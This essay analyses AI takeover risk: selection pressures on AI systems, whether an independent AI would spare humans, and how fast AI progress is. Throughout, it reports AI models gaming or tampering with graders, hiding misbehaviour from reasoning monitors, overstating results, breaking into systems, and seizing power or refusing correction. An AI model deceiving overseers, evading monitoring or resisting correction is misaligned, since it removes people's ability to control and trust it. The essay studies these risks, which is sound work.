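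One very caring AI would not solve the problem. Mohseni shows that care for people is a public good among AI systems, since every system that cares about people benefits when another provides for people. The most caring systems give the most, so they grow more slowly than less caring ones, which keep their resources.

All of this assumes that systems spread by keeping resources. Today, AI systems mostly own nothing and spread because companies earn money by selling them, so the result applies more directly to the companies than to their AI. It would apply to AI systems themselves if they came to own assets and pay for their own compute.

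Lo and Zhao define "aligned" differently from Mohseni. For Lo and Zhao it describes behaviour, so an AI copy is aligned whenever it provides the service, even if that behaviour spread only because people restore helpers. For Mohseni it is the weight an AI gives to people's welfare. An AI that gives people resources only in return for their work has an alignment of zero in his model but could count as fully aligned in theirs. Lo and Zhao's finding that alignment can persist therefore does not mean that AI would care about people. In both models, helping must bring systems an advantage that outweighs what they lose by it. People's refusal to restore unhelpful systems is a penalty in Mohseni's sense.

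### Do developers breed AI as farmers breed animals?

Boudry and Friederich (2025) object in *The Selfish Machine?* that we can infer very little about what selection will produce from the fact that Lewontin's conditions are met. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has made many dogs meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Blind selection produces selfish creatures, but AI developers choose which systems to keep and have good reason to discard those that deceive or disobey. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI would be very dangerous if it went feral, meaning it reproduced without human supervision and competed for resources.

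Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix, arguing that competition often determines what developers select, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection makes little practical difference. A developer that breeds out selfish traits may lose to one that doesn't. It may also be too late to breed out a trait once people depend on a system, just as nobody could now shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

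Boudry and Friederich reply that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its poor security. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, though some critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

These examples are less reassuring for an unsteered transition. National and international regulators helped make flying and nuclear power safe, and comparable rules for AI would be a form of steering. Without such rules, the breeding objection relies mainly on customers to demand safety. Airline passengers do so because they are on the plane, but much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since breeders have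 also produced fighting dogs and an army could breed AI to kill. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* similarly says that tame AI would serve humanity or, at least, "whoever owns the machine".

Breeders also have to recognise the trait they want. Lo and Zhao model developers who penalise systems they judge unhelpful by restricting their spread, but who misjudge one system in ten. Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15% and escaping control by 20%. Helpful systems then grow fastest only if the penalty reduces a system's growth by between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is weaker, openly unhelpful systems grow fastest. If it is harsher, fakers grow fastest, because developers sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake and never penalise successful fakers.

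Boudry and Friederich think arguments about deception risk being circular, since an AI that schemes to avoid being bred out must already be selfish. But fakers in Lo and Zhao's model need no such motive. They only have to appear by chance or through training, and the test then favours them. Some evidence suggests this is a practical problem. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid it instead of stopping. They also report that in a 2026 test at OpenAI, many of the actions taken by roughly 1,200 AI agents were attempts to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 agents took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

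Developers can continue to breed AI only while they control its reproduction. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, they recommend absolute and complete central control over AI reproduction. An unsteered transition by definition has no such control. Many developers compete, and some publish their models for anyone to copy and modify. Boudry and Friederich argue that sharing innovations so widely makes AI's evolution less Darwinian, because lines of descent become tangled. Sharing also means that no developer can withdraw a bad variant once others have copied it.

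Breeding will probably keep most commercial AI useful to its buyers in the early years. If developers later lost control of AI's reproduction, the effects might take a long time to show. Lo and Zhao estimate that if people then treated all systems alike and helping reduced a system's reproduction by 5% per AI cycle, the ratio of fully helpful to wholly self-directed systems would fall to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation, or 50 cycles. The change was much slower in three simulated cases where people continued to favour helpful systems. At least 87% of AI activity was still helpful on average during the first generation, and the population typically took 12 to 45 human generations to settle near its long-run level. In one of those cases, only 20% of AI activity was helpful in the long run, which was too little for people to survive. Good behaviour soon after people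 lost control would therefore be weak evidence that it would last.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would shape superintelligent AI. They think the AI would more plausibly plan its own development and choose which traits to keep. That would remove the danger from blind selection, but people still wouldn't choose those traits, and their survival would depend on the AI's goals.

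## Whether an AI that does not need people would spare them

An AI population that can run its own power stations, make its own chips and defend itself has nothing to gain by trading with people. Whether people survive then depends on what it wants and how much it would have to give up to leave them alive. Writers who otherwise disagree sharply accept that an AI with no concern for people, and no outside reason to keep them, would probably kill them as a side effect of pursuing other goals. They dispute how likely such indifference is and whether a little concern would be enough to save people.

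### Three ways people could die

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, excluding cases where they buy it through deals they mostly keep. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort, and the figures are his personal judgement. The estimates don't cover a transition in which people hand over power gradually.

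Many people could die in the takeover itself, because killing them might help an AI seize or keep power. Failed attempts could kill many too. This danger comes mainly from AI that is only somewhat stronger than humanity. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), by the president of MIRI, gives a reason that would also apply to stronger AI. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and removing them might be easier than watching them forever. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He is probably right about an AI that is already secure, but an AI that is not yet secure could still have reason to kill people.

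Greenblatt finds some reassurance in the fact that human coups tend to kill a small part of a country's population. Readers of his notes objected that coup leaders want people to rule over and foreign governments to trade with, while an AI would need neither. This objection weakens the comparison considerably, but an AI that was steadily gaining power without mass killing might still avoid it because killing would provoke resistance.

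Industry could also kill people by destroying their habitat, much as the reservoir floods the anthill in Hawking's analogy. If factories, mines and power stations spread fast enough, they could overheat the planet or strip it of living things. Soares says the biosphere would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more plausible and more important danger.

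Finally, an AI might kill people on purpose, or change them against their will in ways they would consider as bad as death. People feature heavily in AI training, so a system could develop odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of people now alive.

| Cause of death | Greenblatt's chance of extinction | Wider harm |
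|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| Takeover and holding on to power | 5%, if industrial growth has not already killed everyone | About 25% of people die on average |
| Deliberate killing | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

If the three risks are independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96), or about 22%, close to his rounded 25%. In the remaining cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die across all cases is roughly half. He later became less optimistic and put the chance that industrial growth kills most people at about 35%.

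Christiano also gives a takeover around a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he considers war between powerful AI systems the most likely cause. AI systems as a whole would gain almost nothing by growing a few days faster, but that lead could decide a war between two of them. An AI that would otherwise have left people alone might take their land and energy because a rival was about to do so.

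### The price of sparing Earth

Some people expect superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky answers them with a calculation about sunlight. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and considers leaving a gap so that light still reaches Earth. Earth has a radius R of about 6,400 km and orbits at a distance d of about 150 million km, so the share of the Sun's output that it intercepts is

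πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of a 170-billion-dollar fortune, which was roughly Bernard Arnault's, is $77. Arnault would not miss the money, but he will not send it to a stranger just because he is rich. He would have to want to.

Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted people to live could keep everyone alive even in a much smaller solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He is right that abundance gives an indifferent AI no reason to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. But his argument also implies that even slight concern for people could be enough for an AI to spare them, if that concern took the form of a willingness to give up a small share of its wealth.

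Time probably matters more than sunlight to an AI whose goal is to spread across the universe. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI that sets out later can settle fewer of them. Greenblatt estimates how much such an AI would lose by taking care of people first.

| What the AI preserves | Delay to its expansion | Share of long-run resources lost |
|---|---|---|
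| Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably under a year | Probably under a billionth |
| People, in shelters | Probably under a month | Well under a billionth |
| Digital copies of people's minds | Time to scan everyone | Perhaps a trillionth |

Christiano reaches similar figures, guessing that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. Burning living things for fuel would add little. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Burning the entire biosphere would therefore give the AI a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight.

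Sparing people would be a much greater sacrifice for some kinds of AI. An impatient one might see a month's delay as a large loss, though Greenblatt notes that it would also care less about taking over and be more willing to make deals. Competition is more worrying. If several AI systems are racing to industrialise and cannot agree to slow down, whichever one pauses to build shelters could lose a large part of its eventual share, even though the pause would barely reduce their combined total. Protecting people is then a public good, as in Mohseni's model of caring AI systems.

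### Would slight concern be enough?

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature, avoiding harm to strangers they mostly don't care about, and honouring gods they doubt exist. He sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it, and knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that rules this out. He can imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that an AI would care this much to 50%, but not to 10%.

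Greenblatt's figure for deaths from industrial growth depends on the same idea. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would fail because of impatience, competition or neglect. Together these give a 68% chance that the motive exists and succeeds. He also gives a 30% chance to a larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which lowers the overall chance of failure to about 15% and raises the 68% to 72%. That leaves about a quarter of cases in which industrial growth kills a high fraction of people.

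The risk of neglect deserves more attention than it usually gets. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are bad at carrying out small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. A company may prefer not to destroy a rare orchid and still pave over it because nobody was assigned to check for orchids. He thinks an AI reorganising a whole planet would be better able to remember such priorities.

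Kindness accounts for only part of the 85%. An AI could also have a motive to spare people if another civilisation cared about beings like them and offered it something in return. The AI might meet such a civilisation in space. It might also spare people because it predicts that civilisations it never meets would reciprocate, an idea known as acausal trade. In later discussion, Greenblatt attributed about 60% of the chance of a small motive to trade. He put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to devote a ten-billionth of its resources to people at only 35%.

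The possibility that someone would pay an AI to keep people alive is weak support for a forecast of survival, because nobody has evidence that such buyers exist. One reader of Greenblatt's notes argues that an AI would do better to store scans of people than to keep them alive, because it could offer scans to curious collectors as well as altruists, while only altruists would pay for a living population. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell stored minds to aliens, but does not expect this to reassure someone who asks why AI would kill us.

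A more basic objection is that a small share of an enormous total can still be enormous. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (Nesov, 2025) puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. A billionth of them is four galaxies, each with perhaps a hundred billion stars. Another of Greenblatt's readers compares the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI that slightly liked having people around might likewise choose four galaxies over Earth every time.

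Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, one that would lead an AI to give up a billionth of what it has even after learning how much it could do with that share. He thinks people often behave this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. But he grants that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare people, because it would have no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first.

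The structure of an AI's preferences matters as much as their strength. A system that treats killing people as forbidden could spare them even if it had to give up almost everything else it valued, while one that adds up the value of every outcome might not spare them even if doing so required giving up very little. GPT-4o treated infecting everyone with tumours as forbidden, but nobody knows whether such refusals would persist in systems that set their own goals and design their successors.

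### Caring about people in the right way

Soares also argues in his essay that making a highly capable AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts after it reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved version rather than preserve the originals. Similarly, people who set out to preserve a wilderness might also decide to end the suffering of the animals in it, and the result would no longer be a wilderness.

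In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might have learned only part of what people value, which is different from having learned all of it and giving it a low weight. An AI that gave the full set of human values a low weight would eventually act on them once it had satisfied its stronger desires, but an AI that had learned only some of them might use its spare resources on something that people would hate.

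Greenblatt answers that an AI would need only one fairly simple kind of concern to spare people, which is respect for what existing intelligent beings want. He asks readers to imagine humans meeting aliens who want to keep living on their own planet, and he doubts that the humans would do anything to them that the aliens would consider as bad as death. He thinks commercial training could plausibly give AI a little of this respect without any serious effort at alignment.

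His critics call this generalising from one example, since humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed. One of them adds that if such respect came so easily, developers could strengthen it and alignment would be nearly solved. This second objection seems too hasty, because a weak motive to spare people when doing so requires almost no sacrifice could be common even if a motive strong enough to govern everything an AI does is rare and hard to produce.

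Respecting people's wishes is also easier than working out what is best for them, because an AI can ask. Unlike Conitzer's ants, which couldn't tell their humans that they didn't want to live beside anteater farms, people could say that they wanted to keep their bodies, their children and a breathable atmosphere. Soares's worry therefore applies mostly to an AI that wouldn't care about the answer. It could also apply to one that let people make foolish choices, such as permanently committing themselves to a fashionable idea.

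But small preferences can also harm people. If an AI acts on preferences worth a billionth of its resources, it may also have equally small ones for making Earth more orderly, more beautiful or better for whales. Selection among AI systems could also remove a slight concern for people, so such concern in the first superintelligence would protect them for long only if its successors kept it.

### An AI with no reason to attack

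Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that AI systems with legal rights, such as the right to own property, would have less reason to deceive or rebel. A critic replied that the systems would still harm people whenever they benefited from it. Barnett answered that as people lose influence over the world, harming them becomes easier but also less useful. Hunter-gatherers today, for example, almost never obstruct anyone's plans, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

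This is a good argument against expecting a secure AI to attack people out of fear. It is weaker against the danger from industrial growth. Hunter-gatherers once lived on most of the world's habitable land and lost nearly all of it, largely to farmers and herders who wanted the land itself. Barnett considers a similar objection about wild animals, which people often kill by clearing forests and not because the animals threaten them. He gives three reasons why people would fare better:

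- They can negotiate and keep agreements, so a society of AI systems could include them more easily.
- AI systems may want rules that protect weaker agents, because newer systems will one day overtake them.
- People may enhance their own abilities, or move their minds to computers, and so remain relevant.

The second reason depends on neither kindness nor usefulness. Human societies protect the old partly because everyone expects to become old, and AI systems might protect people because they expect to be surpassed themselves. However, the critic argues that human norms are stable because nearly everyone wants to follow them and the majority opposes the few who don't. Among AI systems that obeyed rules only when they benefited from doing so, a rule would last only as long as someone enforced it. The strongest systems could also agree on a rule that protected every AI but not people.

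Mohseni agrees that Barnett's argument works for an AI whose wants are limited. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, then when cooperation ends, people still have what they had before AI. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at such a system. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered no one, he writes, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. Customers pay for AI that works hard on difficult problems. He gives the example of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. During a computer-security test, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and had it print out the answer.

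The example shows persistence at a set task, not a desire for unlimited resources. A chess program competes for every pawn but does not try to acquire anything outside the game. But modest wants would protect people only if nearly all powerful AI systems had them. As Greenblatt points out, if even some of these systems want rapid industrial growth, it will happen unless the others prevent it or reach an agreement with them.

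### How much alignment it would take

Mohseni puts part of this dispute into a formula. An AI in his model gives weight α to people's payoff and weight 1 − α to its own output, so α is its alignment, from 0 to 1. Now consider an AI that is fully independent of people and can take everything. Leaving them a share x of all resources costs it κx in output, where κ is its capability. It does better by leaving them that share only if

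α × (people's payoff) > (1 − α) × κx.

People regain their pre-AI baseline, a payoff b_H of 0.632, when their share reaches x_h. Each further unit of resources helps them less than the one before, so the AI gets the most human benefit for its sacrifice right at that point. An arrangement that leaves both sides better off therefore requires at least

α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

With b_H fixed, the result depends only on the product of κ and x_h.

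| AI's capability, κ | Share that people need, x_h | Minimum alignment, α |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.994 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | One billionth | 0.0000016 |
| One trillion | One billionth | 0.9994 |

The first row supports the pessimists, since almost nothing short of near-perfect alignment is enough. The fourth supports Christiano and Greenblatt, since the slightest concern might be enough. The third row has ten times the capability of the first, but people need a tenth as much, so the two changes cancel out.

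These are minimum values. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the first row rises to 0.96 and the fourth to 0.0000027. The required alignment hardly falls if people settle for less than the pre-AI baseline. With the numbers in the first row, an AI with alignment below about 0.91 would prefer to leave people nothing.

The values of α also depend on the units used for the AI's output. Units a thousand times larger would lower κ in the first row from 100 to 0.1 and the minimum α from 0.94 to about 0.016. So 0.94 does not mean that an AI must be 94% aligned in any ordinary sense. The direction of change is meaningful when the units stay the same. The minimum rises towards 1 if AI's uses for resources grow faster than people's needs shrink, and falls towards 0 if people's needs shrink faster.

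Expanding into space doesn't settle which of these will happen. If AI multiplied the available resources by a billion, people would need only a billionth of their previous share. But an AI that valued each additional galaxy as much as the last would also get a billion times as much from the whole, so κ would rise by the same factor that x_h fell, and the minimum would not change. This is the peach-buyer's objection in mathematical form. The fourth row assumes that κ has risen only tenfold while the share people need has shrunk to almost nothing. That could be true of an AI whose wants level off, or one that sets aside a fixed share of its wealth for people.

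Mohseni calls the assumption that an AI's demand for resources keeps growing in this way the premise of insatiable goals, and he accepts that it could be false. He thinks technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use whatever it gets. Instrumental convergence partly supports the premise, but whether extra resources keep adding benefit without limit depends on a superintelligence's goals, which nobody has yet observed.

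His model can also represent concern that is partly misplaced. Suppose a fraction ψ of the AI's concern is for people's real welfare and the rest is for something that sharing resources doesn't affect. The AI then behaves as if its alignment were αψ / (1 − α + αψ). An AI with an alignment of 0.00001 would comfortably pass the minimum in the fourth row, but if only a tenth of its concern were for people's real welfare, its effective alignment would be about 0.000001, which is too low. This is a mild version of Soares's worry, because misplaced concern in the model is only wasted and never gives the AI a reason to replace people with something it likes better.

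### Living at an AI's discretion

An AI could spare people without sparing much else. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cared very slightly about people might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived in shelters. It might also scan their brains and run the copies on computers. He does not count this as death if people agree to it or would accept it on reflection, but many people would consider it the end of their lives. Someone who hears that humanity has a good chance of surviving a takeover probably does not picture either outcome.

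Nesov considers it likely that people will survive on a tiny share of the universe's resources and permanently lose their influence over the rest. He argues that factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers extract something valuable from them, whereas a superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to run their lives badly. If it kept people at all, it could keep them very well, since even a star of their own would be only one of about 4 × 10²⁰ within reach. But this depends on the superintelligence having at least a little concern for people, like the concern that might lead humans to spare a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so was safe and took few resources. The AI systems would also have to preserve that concern in all their successors.

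People might want a say as well as a living, and that could be harder to get. Mohseni considers people who value the ability to correct the AI so much that no gain in consumption could make up for losing it. If the AI has all the bargaining power, they are better off than before AI only if

α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c).

Here c is the weight people put on control, ρ is how likely they are to use it to correct the AI, and g is how far the AI's own goal is met, from 0 to 1. If c is 0.5 and g is 1, the minimum alignment is 0.5 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.67 when ρ is 1. The AI needs to care more about people when correction is more likely, because it has more to lose by allowing it. Capability doesn't appear in this formula, so the requirement remains even for an AI with modest wants. Such an AI might be willing to feed everyone but still refuse to let them change its goals.

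People in this position could have long lives, good medicine and governments that managed their local affairs. They could ask for more land, or for the AI to stop a project that frightened them, and it might agree. But they would have no leverage if it refused, and no way to enforce the old terms if a later version of the AI cared slightly less about them.

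## How the speed of AI progress changes the first years

People have leverage over AI only while it depends on them, so the length of that period matters, as does what they do during it. Courts, companies and voters could deal with most problems as they appeared if AI took thirty years to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, but if it took eighteen months, developers would retire systems before anyone had settled how to handle them. The main reason to expect a short period is that AI can do AI research.

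### When AI does the research

Better software gets more out of the same compute, and finding it takes research. Let r be the number of times software ability doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. The easy ideas tend to come first, so each doubling of ability takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Now suppose AI supplies all the effort, and software that is twice as able does research twice as fast. Each doubling then takes

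2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first one takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time until ability is 32 times higher | Time until it is 1,024 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
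| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 10 years | 53 years |

With r = 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many, including the first, would fit within about 41 months. That can't happen in practice, because algorithms can only become so efficient, and long before they reached that limit the AI researchers would run short of the chips they need to test their ideas. Suppose that for this reason software twice as able does research only 1.41 times as fast. With r = 2, each doubling also takes 1.41 times as much effort as the last, so every doubling takes 12 months and the explosion becomes steady growth.

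Forethought, a research nonprofit, published several studies of this feedback in 2025. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r from past improvements in software, and most of their estimates were around 1 or higher. That makes an explosion possible, but the estimates come from periods when human researchers had growing amounts of compute, so they are weak evidence about AI researchers with a fixed amount.

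Data could also slow AI progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with the publicly known methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model design made it only 3.7 times more efficient. If that holds for large models, AI that was very good at designing models would be working on the smaller source of progress. However, some of the gains from data came from better filtering, which AI could also improve.

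Factories are slower still. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a separate feedback loop in which robots build factories that make more robots. They think AI-directed robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. That would be very fast for heavy industry but slow compared with the later doublings in the first row of the table.

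This difference in speed affects survival because AI will depend on people until it can run mines, chip plants and power stations without them. Those take time to build, even with much better software, so people might keep some leverage for years after a software explosion. But a superintelligence could do a lot of damage in that time, or persuade people to build what it needed.

### How fast progress was in late 2026

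Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that the feedback has begun. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

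AI was mostly assisting human researchers, so the model above, which assumes that AI supplies all the effort, did not yet apply. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest AI model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

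A one-off jump from training models to reason at length could also explain the speedup. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began this kind of training, and that nobody attributed that to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so they may have had the same one later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to the link between reasoning models and faster progress, since three of its four measures sped up around the time those models arrived. The data up to October 2026 fit both a one-off jump and real feedback from AI research, but feedback should make progress speed up again in 2027, while a one-off jump would leave it fast but steady.

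OpenAI published a record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss across the 13 models in the record fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and that it expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI would reach that range in about five months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

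But loss is a poor guide to how fast overall ability is growing. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of ability. AI therefore improved a great deal in the years when the curve was nearly flat, so a sevenfold change in its slope does not mean that ability is growing seven times as fast. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

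The drop also does not prove that AI caused it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then collected two years of ordinary research gains at once. Pachocki largely agrees, attributing the drop mostly to long-term research and compute and a smaller part to automation. But he thinks AI could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics.

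Direct tests of AI's research ability have produced less impressive results. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Human volunteers spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain, which would cost roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

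Evidence from everyday work inside AI companies is similar. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while forecasts based on benchmarks imply tasks dozens of times longer. This is good evidence that AI was not close to running a laboratory alone, but weaker evidence against a doubling of research speed, since people can get a lot done by handing hundreds of short tasks to AI.

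Forecasters disagree about what comes next. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every forecaster in the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast would lose much of its support if nostalgebraist were right.

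On the same day, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out an opposing view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the idea that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones, and they expect the slow adaptation of people and organisations to limit how quickly it has effects. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

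Their argument is strong for hospitals, courts and most companies, where staff have to learn new routines and somebody has to accept liability. It is weaker for AI research, because the company that builds the system is also its first user and can start the same day. The Epoch AI test and Naam's figures support their argument on open-ended work. But abilities that models lacked in one year have often arrived in the next, so a gap measured in autumn 2026 is not a good reason to expect one in 2030. The most defensible reading is probably that AI has begun to speed up its own development, by an amount nobody knows well, and that no one has shown whether each gain will make the next one come faster.

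### Less time to notice, catch up or legislate

Faster progress leaves less time to find out that something is wrong. METR (2026) pointed out in July that an acceleration in capabilities shows up only after somebody has built the more capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If ability had been doubling every two months, it would have more than tripled by the time the review appeared.

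The tests may also become less reliable. METR's *Notes* includes a finding from November that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their skills, often because the setting looks fake. Given a few years, researchers could build better tests and watch how systems behave in ordinary use, but if generations are only a few months apart, they might still be studying one model while its successor designs the next.

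Faster progress also widens the gap in ability between developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is 6 to 7 months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. If ability doubles every six months, a lead of six and a half months makes the leader's AI about twice as capable, which is an advantage in the market. If ability doubles every two months, the same lead makes it more than nine times as capable, which might be enough to win a war. In a slow takeoff, several developers would probably reach each level of ability within a short time of one another, and none could easily overpower the rest.

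Fast AI progress weakens law more than other responses, because laws take effect after fixed delays. Most measures in one bill before the US Congress would take effect 18 months after it passed. In that time, AI ability would grow 8-fold if it doubled every six months and 512-fold if it doubled every two months. When progress is speeding up, it also matters when legislators act. In the r = 2 example, a rule passed at the beginning would take effect when ability had grown about threefold from its starting level, but if the rule passed 18 months later, ability would have grown nearly seventyfold by the time it took effect.

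Some laws would survive rapid AI progress better than others. A rule that named particular models or tests would be out of date by the time it took effect, while a duty to pay for harm or a limit on new data centres would still apply. Regulators would have to understand the systems well enough to enforce even these laws, and they might need AI to do so.

### Why people might halt when both sides could gain

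If people could foresee that AI was about to stop needing them, they might first try to make a deal in which they allow progress to continue and AI systems promise them a good share of the results. Mohseni shows why this may fail even if both sides want it.

His model has two periods. After the first, people can halt the move to more capable and more independent AI, and people and AI then each keep what they have. If people let the move go ahead, the two sides bargain again, with AI in a stronger position. People therefore halt the move whenever they expect the later bargain to leave them with less than they have now.

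Imagine that people and AI divide an output of 100 equally. If development continues, output will rise to 1,000. AI could promise people 100, which would double what they have and leave 900 for AI. But once AI no longer needs them, it could refuse to give them more than 20, and nobody could make it keep its word. People who foresee this will halt development and keep their 50, although both sides would have preferred the promised division. Political scientists use the same reasoning to explain wars in which a declining power attacks a rising one while it still can.

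A binding promise would remove the problem, but it would have to hold even if the AI later became cleverer than whoever enforces it. Its terms would reflect how strong each side was when they made it, so people would do best to secure it early. Enough alignment would also work, because an AI that cared about people would treat them well later without being forced to.

A slower takeoff might help a little. People and AI could make a series of small promises to each other, and people could punish AI for each one it broke while it still needed them. That would build up a record of good conduct, but people couldn't tell from the record whether AI had meant its promises or kept them only to avoid punishment. The final promise, covering the time after AI becomes independent, would be as hard to enforce as in a faster takeoff.

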